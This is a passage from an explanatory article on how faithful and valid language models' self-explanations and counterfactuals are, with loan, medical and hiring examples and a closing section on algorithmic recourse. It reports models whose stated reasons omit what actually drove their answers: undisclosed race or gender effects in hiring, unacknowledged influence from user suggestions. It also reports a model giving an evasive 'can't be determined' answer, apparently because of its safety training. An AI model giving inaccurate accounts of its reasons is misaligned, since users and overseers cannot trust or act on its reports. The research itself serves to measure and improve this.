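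A model might also be able to predict where its decision changes but not work out which change is smallest. To test this, the researchers showed each model a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest in Gower distance. The models that don't reason at length before answering scored 58% to 72%, compared with 25% for guessing, so poor arithmetic may be part of their problem. The three reasoning models scored at least 98%, and o3 got all 1,000 questions right. Yet when o3 was asked for the smallest change to a house that would alter its decision, its answers worked only 40% of the time.

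Mayne and colleagues also tried three other measures of distance and twenty rewordings of each request, using Llama 3.3 70B and the house data. None produced explanations that were both valid and minimal. Making the other models' output more random made little difference.

The models did not seem to predict their own behavior. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while looking for the smallest change to a house. The model compared candidates carefully, but it treated the boundary as belonging to some other model it could not examine. None of the samples included a prediction of the model's own answer for the revised house.

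The researchers then gave the model new instructions with six steps: propose a change, imagine seeing the revised house in a new conversation and predict the answer, decide whether the change works, adjust it, repeat for at least five candidates, and choose the smallest one that works. The instructions also included a warning that an independent copy of the model would judge the result. DeepSeek-R1 followed the steps, but validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and excess distance got slightly worse, from 0.025 to 0.033.

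In one sample of reasoning from this experiment, the model predicted the effect of a change without considering where its own cut-off was. It had to bring a house with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors below $1.5 million. It identified removing 500 square feet as the smallest change on offer and concluded that this would probably be enough, because area matters a lot to price. (It also failed to divide the distances by four, but this didn't affect which change was smallest.)

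Mayne and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because it rewards models for knowing about the world and never for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. That fits the evidence, but the six-step experiment covers only one model and one task, so it doesn't show that models can't learn to predict their own behavior.

### What each error costs

Suppose a language model turns down a loan applicant who has $12,000 of card debt, but would approve her at $8,000. If its explanation gives a target of $10,000, she spends months paying off $2,000 and the model refuses her again. If the target is $1,000, she will get the loan, but only after paying off $7,000 more than she had to, which could take all her savings or another year.

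Rerunning the application shows whether the suggested change alters the decision, but not whether the change is larger than necessary. A debt of $1,000 does change the decision, so it passes this check. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that unnecessarily large changes are the more likely mistake when somebody simply asks what would have to be different. Asking for the smallest change instead makes the model more likely to suggest one that doesn't alter the decision.

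Someone with access to the model can find an overshoot by trying values between the original and the suggested one. In the blood pressure example, the model gives a high rating at 135 and a low one at 110, so the clinician tries 122. The rating is low. She then tries 128 (high), 125 (low), 126 (low) and 127 (low). After these five queries, she knows that the rating switches between 127 and 128, and that the last 17 points of the suggested 25-point drop don't affect it. This assumes that the rating switches only once between 110 and 135. Checking a few more values, such as 115 and 132, would make that assumption safer.

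She probably shouldn't treat 127 as a target, though. Llama's income predictions were least stable near the boundary, where rewording the question could change the answer. If the same is true here, the model might rate a reading of 127 as high risk if a colleague phrased the request differently, and 124 would be safer. The minimal counterfactual best describes the model's boundary, but someone who needs a favorable decision should aim a little past it.

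How far to go beyond the stated change depends on the burden of each extra step. Paying another $500 off a card balance is a low-cost way to reduce the risk of a second refusal. Lowering a patient's blood pressure by another five points could mean a higher dose and more side effects, so a clinician has less reason to add a margin that serves only to change the model's decision.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

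Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were more often able to reverse their own verdict by editing a text. They tested ten models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited each text to reverse its verdict and judged the edited version. The share of edits that succeeded rose, on average, by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

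Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often than larger ones, but their main results don't support this. In 18 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same developer on the same task, the larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12, less often in five and equally often in one.

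Much of the disagreement comes from which model sizes the researchers tested. With the plainest request and the film reviews, Llama's success rate rises from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 44% at 3 billion and 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. Qwen's rises from 17% for its smallest model to 92% at 32 billion and 94% at 72 billion. The 11.9-point figure averages large gains among small models with very small gains among large ones. The smallest model whose size Mayne and colleagues give has 27 billion parameters, so they were looking mainly at the range where extra size makes little difference.

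The tasks also differ in how precise the change must be. In Kalyvas and colleagues' example, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. A model can make that edit without knowing how negative a review must be before it classifies it as negative. Changing a house's area by the right amount requires knowing roughly where the cut-off is. Arithmetic requires even more precision, because the revised problem has to produce one exact number. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' tests with the plain request, no model's revised arithmetic problems did so more than 13% of the time in a new conversation, while six of the seven models produced valid film review edits at least 84% of the time.

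The same model can do well or badly at nearly the same task. In two of these studies, Llama 3.3 70B predicted whether people earn more than $50,000. Mayne and colleagues gave it only each person's age and education, with a list of permitted values, and it produced a valid change every time they asked for any change that would work. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues gave it a fuller description of each person from census data, including details such as occupation, and its changes were valid 67% of the time. A loan application is more like the fuller description.

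Finally, the researchers mean different things by a minimal change. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, and their largest models' edits still flipped the models' own verdicts most of the time. But they measured how much of the original text survived, which can't show whether a smaller change would have been enough. Replacing "dreadful" with "superb" changes only one word of a long review but moves its meaning from one extreme to the other. By Mayne and colleagues' standard, that might be far more change than was needed. So high flip rates on reviews don't contradict low ones on house prices, and the house-price results are closer to what a borrower or patient needs to know.

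### Explanations that look better and work less often

To improve these explanations, Kalyvas and colleagues asked each model to first list the words that had caused its verdict and then edit only those. The edits matched the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence more closely, and they changed less of the text.

They did not work more reliably. Averaged over all models and both tasks, this approach flipped the verdict 63% of the time, compared with 65% for asking in the same conversation and 62% for the plain request. The strongest Qwen models got worse. The 72-billion-parameter version's rate on film reviews fell from 94% with the plain request to 83%, although the largest Llama model improved from 82% to 89%.

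Dehghanighobadi and colleagues got even more erratic results from a similar method. Mistral Small rose from 0% to more than 70% on arithmetic, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 90% to 47% on hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or provide medical treatment. So an explanation that cites sensible-looking evidence isn't necessarily reliable, because changing that evidence may not change the model's decision.

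The same problem is more pronounced in a medical study. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from a dataset based on US medical licensing exams. After each answer, the researchers picked one of the other options and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then rewrote the case and answered it again.

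In one successful case, the model calculated a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a 50-kilogram patient. When it doubled the patient's weight, its answer correctly doubled from 1,500 units to 3,000. In one failure, the model had chosen a finding typical of Crohn's disease based on a young man's symptoms and scans. To change that answer, it edited the case to make the patient a woman. An automated judge gave the edit the maximum score for plausibility, but the model's answer stayed the same.

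Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B, a model that Google built for medicine, answered 87.1% of the exam questions correctly and gave valid changes in 63.3% of its attempts. The other five models, including fairly recent ones such as GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, together managed about 18%. These figures are not comparable with the flip rates for film reviews, because a valid change had to lead the model to one particular answer out of several, and the automated judge, usually GPT-4o mini, had to find the change plausible and limited in scope. No clinician reviewed the judge's verdicts. Still, a doctor who trusts a model because it does well on exams should not assume that it can also identify what would change its answer.

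### Tests on models from 2026

The newest model in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, o3, dates from April 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Tests on newer models do not repeat the complete tables of houses and patients, but several examine whether models can predict their own behavior, which the models in the experiment seemed unable to do.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back, then compared the predictions with what the models did. They used nine sets of behavioral tests and models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behavior and 0 means no relationship.

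When models were given a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the researchers showed the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was similar, at 0.28. The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave but little extra knowledge of themselves. The three frontier models predicted assistants in general better than smaller models did, but were no more accurate about themselves.

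This task differs from editing an input, so a model could be poor at estimating how often it gives in to users and still be good at saying which blood pressure would change its rating. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to input editing in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, which tests whether models know what their conclusions depend on. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games several times each, and looked for the factual questions on which a model's own forecasts disagreed. They also asked each model to name those questions in advance, from the same scouting reports.

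For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model suggested in advance the question of whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts actually differed on, among other things, how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Overall, the questions that models named in advance matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle of the two lists would have. Reber and colleagues did not change any of the facts and rerun the forecasts, so this result doesn't measure validity, but it is a reason to doubt a model that names the deciding factor before anyone has tested it.

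Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that self-explanations help observers predict a model's behavior, which is evidence that the explanations carry some information. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, the larger being Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, on the measured results of thousands of edits to prompts. Both became much better at saying whether a given edit would change their behavior, including on kinds of prompts not in the training data.

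The improvement did not seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two smaller models on records of each other's behavior, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without this training, predicted the models' behavior about as accurately as the trained models did. Karvonen and colleagues add that predicting the result of an edit isn't useful in itself when one could simply run the edit. The clinician can do so, and she would learn more from resubmitting the record with the value at 110 than from asking the model how sure it is.

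## Check for reasons the explanation leaves out

Suppose a language model turns down a loan applicant and explains that her card balances are too high. This is true, because the model does count high balances against people. But it also refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year, and she has been in hers for four months. Its decisions work like this:

| Card balances | Time in job | Decision |
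|---|---|---|
| High | Under a year | Refused |
| Low | Under a year | Refused |
| High | Over a year | Refused |
| Low | Over a year | Approved |

A credit applicant pays off her cards because the explanation named only her card debt, and the model rejects her again because of a second factor. If the explanation had named both factors, she would have known to wait eight months before reapplying.

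If a credit applicant is told only that her balances are too high, and she could rerun her application with low balances, she might learn in advance that paying them off wouldn't be enough. She still wouldn't know what else to change. An explanation can also cite a factor that made no difference, leading her to spend months on something that doesn't affect the model's decision.

Researchers look for both errors in language models' self-explanations. Some test whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. Others change one input at a time and compare its effect with the explanation's account of it. Their results don't apply to reason codes from a scorecard.

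### Predicting the model's other decisions

A reader who knew both of the lender's rules could have predicted the second refusal. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps with such predictions. They give a second model, the predictor, one record with the first model's decision on it and another record that differs in one or two features. The predictor guesses what the first model will decide about the other record, first without the first model's explanation and then with it. The simulatability gain is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy.

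Raw gains are hard to compare, because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can't improve by more than five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the normalized gain is 0.08/0.30, or 0.27. The predictor is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 without the explanation and in 22 with it, so the explanation removes about 27% of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is also 0.08, but the normalized gain is 0.80. A negative gain means the predictor would have done better without the explanation.

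They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three were medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence). The others covered income, employees who quit, responses to a bank's marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Five language models acted as predictors. These are some of the averages:

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
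|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest gains of the 18. Every model's explanations helped on average, which is the strongest evidence so far that self-explanations contain information about decisions. But predictors given GPT-5.2's explanations were still wrong about 18% of the time. The models' inconsistency explains only part of this error. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 91%, but the actual gain was 35%.

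The gain also varied by subject, averaging 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictors worse (−30%).

Without the explanations, predictors often expected the model's answer to change between two records when it had stayed the same. Much of the benefit came from reducing this mistake. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made it 35% of the time without explanations and 18% with them. That 17-point improvement is larger than its 11-point improvement over all pairs, so the explanations must have helped it less on the pairs where the answer did change. The same is true of the other four predictors. A reader could learn from these explanations that some differences don't matter, but they were less helpful for predicting when the answer would change, and a rejected applicant needs to know which differences would change it.

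In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the explanations became less useful as the records differed in more features, up to five. When a borrower reapplies two years later, her income, debts, address and job may all have changed, and the old explanation may be of little use for the new application.

### When an explanation misleads every reader

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also counted how often all five predictors were wrong after reading an explanation, and they call such explanations "highly misleading". Across the ten models they list, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro between 6% and 8%. These rates include any pairs that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

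In one of the dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to continue.

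The income task shows a different pattern from that result, which looks like a model concealing a preference about sex. Mayne, Kang and colleagues compared pairs that differed in a given feature with pairs that did not. A difference in education made a highly misleading explanation 40% to 60% more likely, and a difference in occupation made one 25% to 29% more likely (the paper gives two figures for each). Differences in sex, race and age had almost no effect.

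They conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features, rather than trying to hide social bias. This is reassuring about discrimination, but it is a problem for someone choosing what to change, because the explanations were more likely to mislead readers about things she can change, such as her education or work, than about her age or race. If the misleading rate is 7% when education stays the same, it would be about 10% or 11% when education changes.

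In the breast cancer task, the worst feature was whether the patient had received radiation therapy, which is again something people decide. It raised the rate by 83%. The degree of malignancy had the most influence on the models' predictions but didn't raise the rate at all, so readers can't assume that explanations fail only on the most important factors.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

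A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if its writer knew nothing about how the model decided. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5.

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude listed her low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then gave both models a record with more education and a longer tenure, and the models disagreed. All five predictors got both models' answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

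Over the whole experiment, self-explanations beat explanations from outside models, which had seen only the record and the answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, depending on the model family. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The advantage is real, but small compared with the gain from outside explanations. In the GPT-5 family, outside explanations gave a normalized gain of 31.7%, nearly nine-tenths of the 35.9% from self-explanations. The proportion was even higher in the other four families.

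A model's fluent explanation of why it refused a loan may be mostly an informed guess about why a model would refuse such a loan. The guess is often good, because models tend to weigh the same factors. It will be least accurate for applicants who were refused for an unusual reason, who probably need an explanation most.

### People gain less than models do

The predictors in that study were all language models, and the weaker ones benefited more, so the size of the gain depends partly on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 77% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79% to 84%.

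In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no general-knowledge question, GPT-4's answer, and a related question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the related question. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it, a normalized gain of 5% by the formula above. With the explanation, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

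Language models doing the same kind of task improved much more, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The models could also decline to guess, which may have lowered their starting scores. The human study was small, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the 5% figure is rough. Even so, the 11% to 37% that Mayne, Kang and colleagues report shouldn't be read as the benefit to a patient or a borrower.

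Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. They had more trouble when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. One participant wrote that the explanation assumed "all conditions align" and that they couldn't tell what the model would say once a condition changed. An applicant who hopes to reverse a decision has the same problem, because she intends to change a condition. A few explanations led some participants who had guessed correctly to switch to a wrong answer because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

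### Medical advice in free text

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health get several paragraphs of advice with reasons, rather than a yes or no. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the prediction test to this kind of answer in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, using questions that the public had sent to a Taiwanese health website.

Researchers had GPT-4 Turbo give advice and explain which of the patient's details had led to each suggestion. They then wrote new questions that combined all of those details with other information, and checked whether the new advice included the same suggestions. It should have done so if the explanation had named everything that mattered.

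Only 51% to 59% of them did, depending on how the researchers asked for the explanation. For news summaries, where the explanation might be that a summary should include the key event, the figures were 81% and 89%. An automated version of the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave similar results for medicine, between 46% and 66%.

Limpijankit and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of someone who sometimes has chest pain when exercising. A model might suggest a longer warm-up and less intense exercise. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The symptom is the same in both questions, but there would have been no reason to mention caffeine when explaining the first answer.

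This makes the low scores less damning than they seem, since good medical advice should respond to new facts. The test also had technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo broke the medical explanations into their parts correctly only 57% of the time, only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained all the stated details, and the students who judged the answers weren't required to have medical training. Still, if anything about a patient has changed since last month, she can't safely rely on the reasons for the advice she got then, even if she still has every symptom the model cited.

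### Measuring what each factor does

Prediction tests show that an explanation is incomplete without showing what is missing. To find the missing factor, someone has to change the inputs.

In *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits or skills 85% of the time and their age 62% of the time, but never their gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. If its explanations had been complete, it would still have preferred the 26-year-old.

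Matton and colleagues made this systematic. They have a second model list the separate pieces of information in a question and then remove or alter one at a time. They collect 50 responses to each version. A piece of information has a large effect if the mix of answers shifts a lot when it changes, and an effect of zero if the mix stays the same. (They measure the shift with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.) They also record how often the explanations cite each piece of information. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two:

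faithfulness = correlation(measured effect, how often explanations cite the factor)

A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relationship.

On 30 questions about patients from US medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food and intravenous fluids. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. For Claude, three of the factors came out like this:

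| Information in the question | Measured effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status had the largest effect of any factor in the question, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A doctor using those explanations to predict how the recommendation might change would have watched her blood pressure and pulse, which had little effect on it.

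The scores are imprecise because they come from only 30 questions. The plausible range for Claude is 0.01 to 0.59, so the ranking of the three models means little. All three models are also old now. The individual cases are better evidence than the averages because they show that the explanation can omit the factor with the most influence.

Matton and colleagues found another kind of omission that could waste an applicant's time. They asked GPT-4o which of two volunteers at a bake sale was generally incompetent, a rich man who was checking the oven or a low-income man who was asking for help with measurements. It almost always answered that this couldn't be determined because the situation was ambiguous. When they removed the mention of the men's wealth, which left the question at least as ambiguous, it often picked the man asking for help. The mention of wealth had probably triggered its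 safety training. An applicant who is told there is "not enough information" will naturally supply more, which won't help if the model was avoiding a sensitive subject.

### Why changing one factor at a time can miss the answer

This method would fail for the loan applicant with high balances and a new job. The model still rejects her application if the lender lowers only her balances or changes only her time in the job. Neither factor appears to have an effect, although together they are the whole reason for the decision.

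Mayne, Kang and colleagues make the related criticism that varying a single factor can't capture how several combine. They also found that applying Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent patients, so they drew their own second records from real data and allowed two features to differ. But when two features change together and the prediction fails, it isn't obvious which one the explanation got wrong.

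Testing every pair of factors would catch the applicant's problem, but an application with ten factors has 45 pairs. A shorter test is to set all the factors named in the explanation to clearly good values at once and leave the rest unchanged. Her explanation lists only card balances. If the model still refuses her with no card debt, something missing from the explanation is enough to cause a refusal on its own. The lender can then test the remaining factors one at a time with the balances held low, and will find the problem when it reaches her time in the job.

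This test also can't reveal a factor that helps the applicant now but could count against her later.

### Unmentioned race and gender in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, changing only the names and other signals of race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. All the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with simple prompts, but when realistic details were added, such as the hiring company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

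Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender on 63 résumés. Its stated reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

One of the rejected candidates might be told that he lacks leadership experience and sign up for a management course. The same résumé got an interview under a different name. The reason he was given might still be true, since his application was probably close to the cutoff and the course might raise it enough. But he doesn't know that other candidates got through without the course. If he did, he might contest the decision instead.

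This is compatible with the income task, where race and sex didn't make explanations more misleading, because the two studies select their cases differently. Karvonen and Marks looked specifically at résumés where race or sex had changed the model's answer. If a feature rarely changes the answer, leaving it out of the explanation rarely misleads anyone.

The bias also changed with the prompt. Adding Meta's company description produced racial differences of 6% to 9% in three leading models when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the differences, and telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. So an employer that tests its explanations with a slightly different prompt from the one it uses for hiring may be testing for the wrong hidden factors. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models also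 responded to membership of alumni networks at historically Black colleges.

### When the hidden reason is the user's own suggestion

A patient might tell a chatbot that she thinks her headaches come from her blood pressure, and the chatbot might answer that blood pressure is the likely cause. The model may have based this answer on her symptoms or only on her suggestion. If it relied only on her suggestion, the answer is no evidence that she was right.

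Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell users which of these happened. They gave eleven frontier models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked for a final line naming any information the answer relied on. To check whether the suggestion mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it and then gave the same answer no more than once in the four repeats.

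Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of influential suggestions and wrongly credited the user in 23% of the other cases, so it was right in 77% of them. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 66%, the best of any model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

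These were trivia questions, so the rates may differ for medical ones. The patient can run the same check by describing her symptoms in a new conversation without mentioning her theory. If the model doesn't bring up blood pressure, it probably gave its first answer because she had suggested it.

### Training models to report their own reasons

Models might get better at these reports with practice. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this with preferences they had created. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five attributes, including ceiling height, and the training data never stated the weights.

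The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices and asked the models to report them. A loan applicant would want the same kind of information, such as how much weight the model gives her balances compared with her time in the job. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training on choices, the models scored close to zero, so common sense couldn't explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half reached 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues found that this training also helped the models report preferences they already had.

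Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) that a model can learn to decide well long before it can accurately report how much weight it gives each factor. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 3 models of several sizes. At one point in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After more training on choices alone, the figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Two smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports tended to be negatively correlated with their choices. A lender that relied on such a model's reports could advise applicants to make changes that count against them.

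In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to other questions. Predictions improved by 35 points when the other question differed only in a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. They improved by 2 points for ordinary related questions, which are more like a borrower's second application.

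Zhou and colleagues used the results of their removal test to train four open models. The trained models scored 85% to 90% on the measure where the best frontier model scored 66%, but one that the researchers examined more closely was still wrong in about one in six responses. Training only on user suggestions made reports about other kinds of information less accurate, so a lender couldn't assume that training on one kind of hidden reason would expose the rest.

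### Good on average, uncertain in a single case

Reading thousands of a lender's explanations will probably help an auditor predict the model's decisions, and an auditor can tolerate some errors. But a rejected applicant has only one explanation. If it came from GPT-5.2 and she read it as well as the predictors did, she would still be wrong in 18% of similar cases and wouldn't know whether hers was one of them.

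The model's stated confidence is a weak guide. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues' data, explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 12 points when the models' stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. The predictors still got 21% of the high-confidence cases wrong. The researchers accept that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

The explanation is still a sensible place to start looking. The applicant can ask the lender to test her card balances first, because the explanation lists them. But she shouldn't empty her savings to pay them off until someone has rerun the model with those balances set to zero and it has approved her application.

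## Turn the changed input into something a person can do

Suppose the lender reruns an application with the card balances set to zero, and the model approves it. The applicant knows one set of figures that would get her the loan, but she still has to find the money. If she pays off her $6,000 of card debt from savings, her next application will show no card debt but $6,000 less in savings, and the lender hasn't tested that combination. If she works extra hours instead, her income will rise too, so a smaller repayment might be enough.

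Most research on this problem studies conventional scoring models, but once a rerun has confirmed that a set of figures would change the decision, the applicant has the same problem whichever kind of model refused her.

### The cheapest change within a person's power

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned recourse into a search problem. Write x for the applicant's current figures, a for a list of changes to them, and f for the model, which returns +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The program looks for the changes that

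minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes a person with figures x can make. She can't get younger, she can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and she can close only a whole number of credit cards. Wachter and colleagues' search has no such set, so its suggested changes could include a different age.

The method works for linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. For these models, the program either finds the smallest change a person could make to reverse the decision or proves that there isn't one. To audit a model, Ustun and colleagues measure the size of a change by how far the person would have to move relative to other people. A size of 0.25 means that the person can't reverse the decision without moving at least one input by 25 percentiles, for example from the median income to the edge of the top quarter.

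One refused cardholder in their tests could have been approved by making a recent payment of $790 instead of nothing. A payment of $515 would also have been enough if the cardholder had had a zero balance in two of the past six months instead of one. The search can also produce bad advice. For a 28-year-old in another dataset, the suggested changes included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model had learned to count such a late payment in an applicant's favor, and the limits on allowed changes didn't rule it out.

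### Refused applicants with no available action

Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a model on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that pushes the model to use fewer inputs as it is raised. The setting barely affected accuracy. At low values, every refused customer had some way to reverse the decision. At higher values, some had none, and the median difficulty score for the others nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was an input recording whether the customer had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

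Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, counted the people with no way out. They listed every combination of inputs that each refused applicant could reach and ran the model on all of them. They did this for three public credit datasets and three kinds of model. (XGBoost and random forests both combine many small decision trees.)

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
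|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit, 5,842 people | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit, 1,000 people | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 120,268 people | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The percentages are the shares of refused applicants who could do nothing to get approved. The real shares are probably higher, because Kothari and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. An applicant who could get approved only by tripling her income would still count as able to get approved.

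Whether refused applicants can do anything to get approved depends heavily on the model. On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could have given some applicants a way to get approved just by choosing XGBoost. But that result may not be stable. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) used the same datasets and reported the same figures for the other two kinds of model, but its XGBoost model left 53.1% of refused home equity applicants with no option.

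Software that ignores the connections between inputs can miss that an applicant has no possible action. An applicant can't add two years to her account history without also getting two years older. Of the home equity applicants whom logistic regression had refused, 22.2% had no possible action, but Ustun and colleagues' program appeared to find one for about 99% when Kothari and colleagues applied only simple rules about each input separately. DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactuals, suggested something impossible to 42.1% of the applicants whom XGBoost had refused.

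The reasons on a denial notice may be no better as a guide. Cheon and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, two common programs that estimate how much each input contributed to a score. For each refused applicant, they listed the top four inputs from each program. With logistic regression on the home equity data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no input that could reverse the decision by itself.

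Those figures slightly understate how well the programs did, since only 41.0% of the refused applicants could get approved by changing one input. Another 36.8% had to change at least two together, and the rest had no change that would get them approved. Among the applicants who needed to change only one input, SHAP named a useful one for just over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five.

Even a useful input can be confusing without a target value. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, refused her at 55%, and approved her again at anything below about 50%. If she had paid down her cards to 55% and then reapplied, the model would have refused her a second time, although it would have approved her earlier at 66%.

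### Side effects of an action

After ruling out impossible changes, researchers still need to predict the side effects of possible ones. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable's value from its direct causes and from factors outside the model. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value, which changes the variables it affects but not the ones that cause it. For example, if a higher salary leads someone to save more, giving her a raise also increases her savings, but a gift from her parents can increase her savings without changing her salary.

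Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with a simple lending rule. A bank approves anyone for whom

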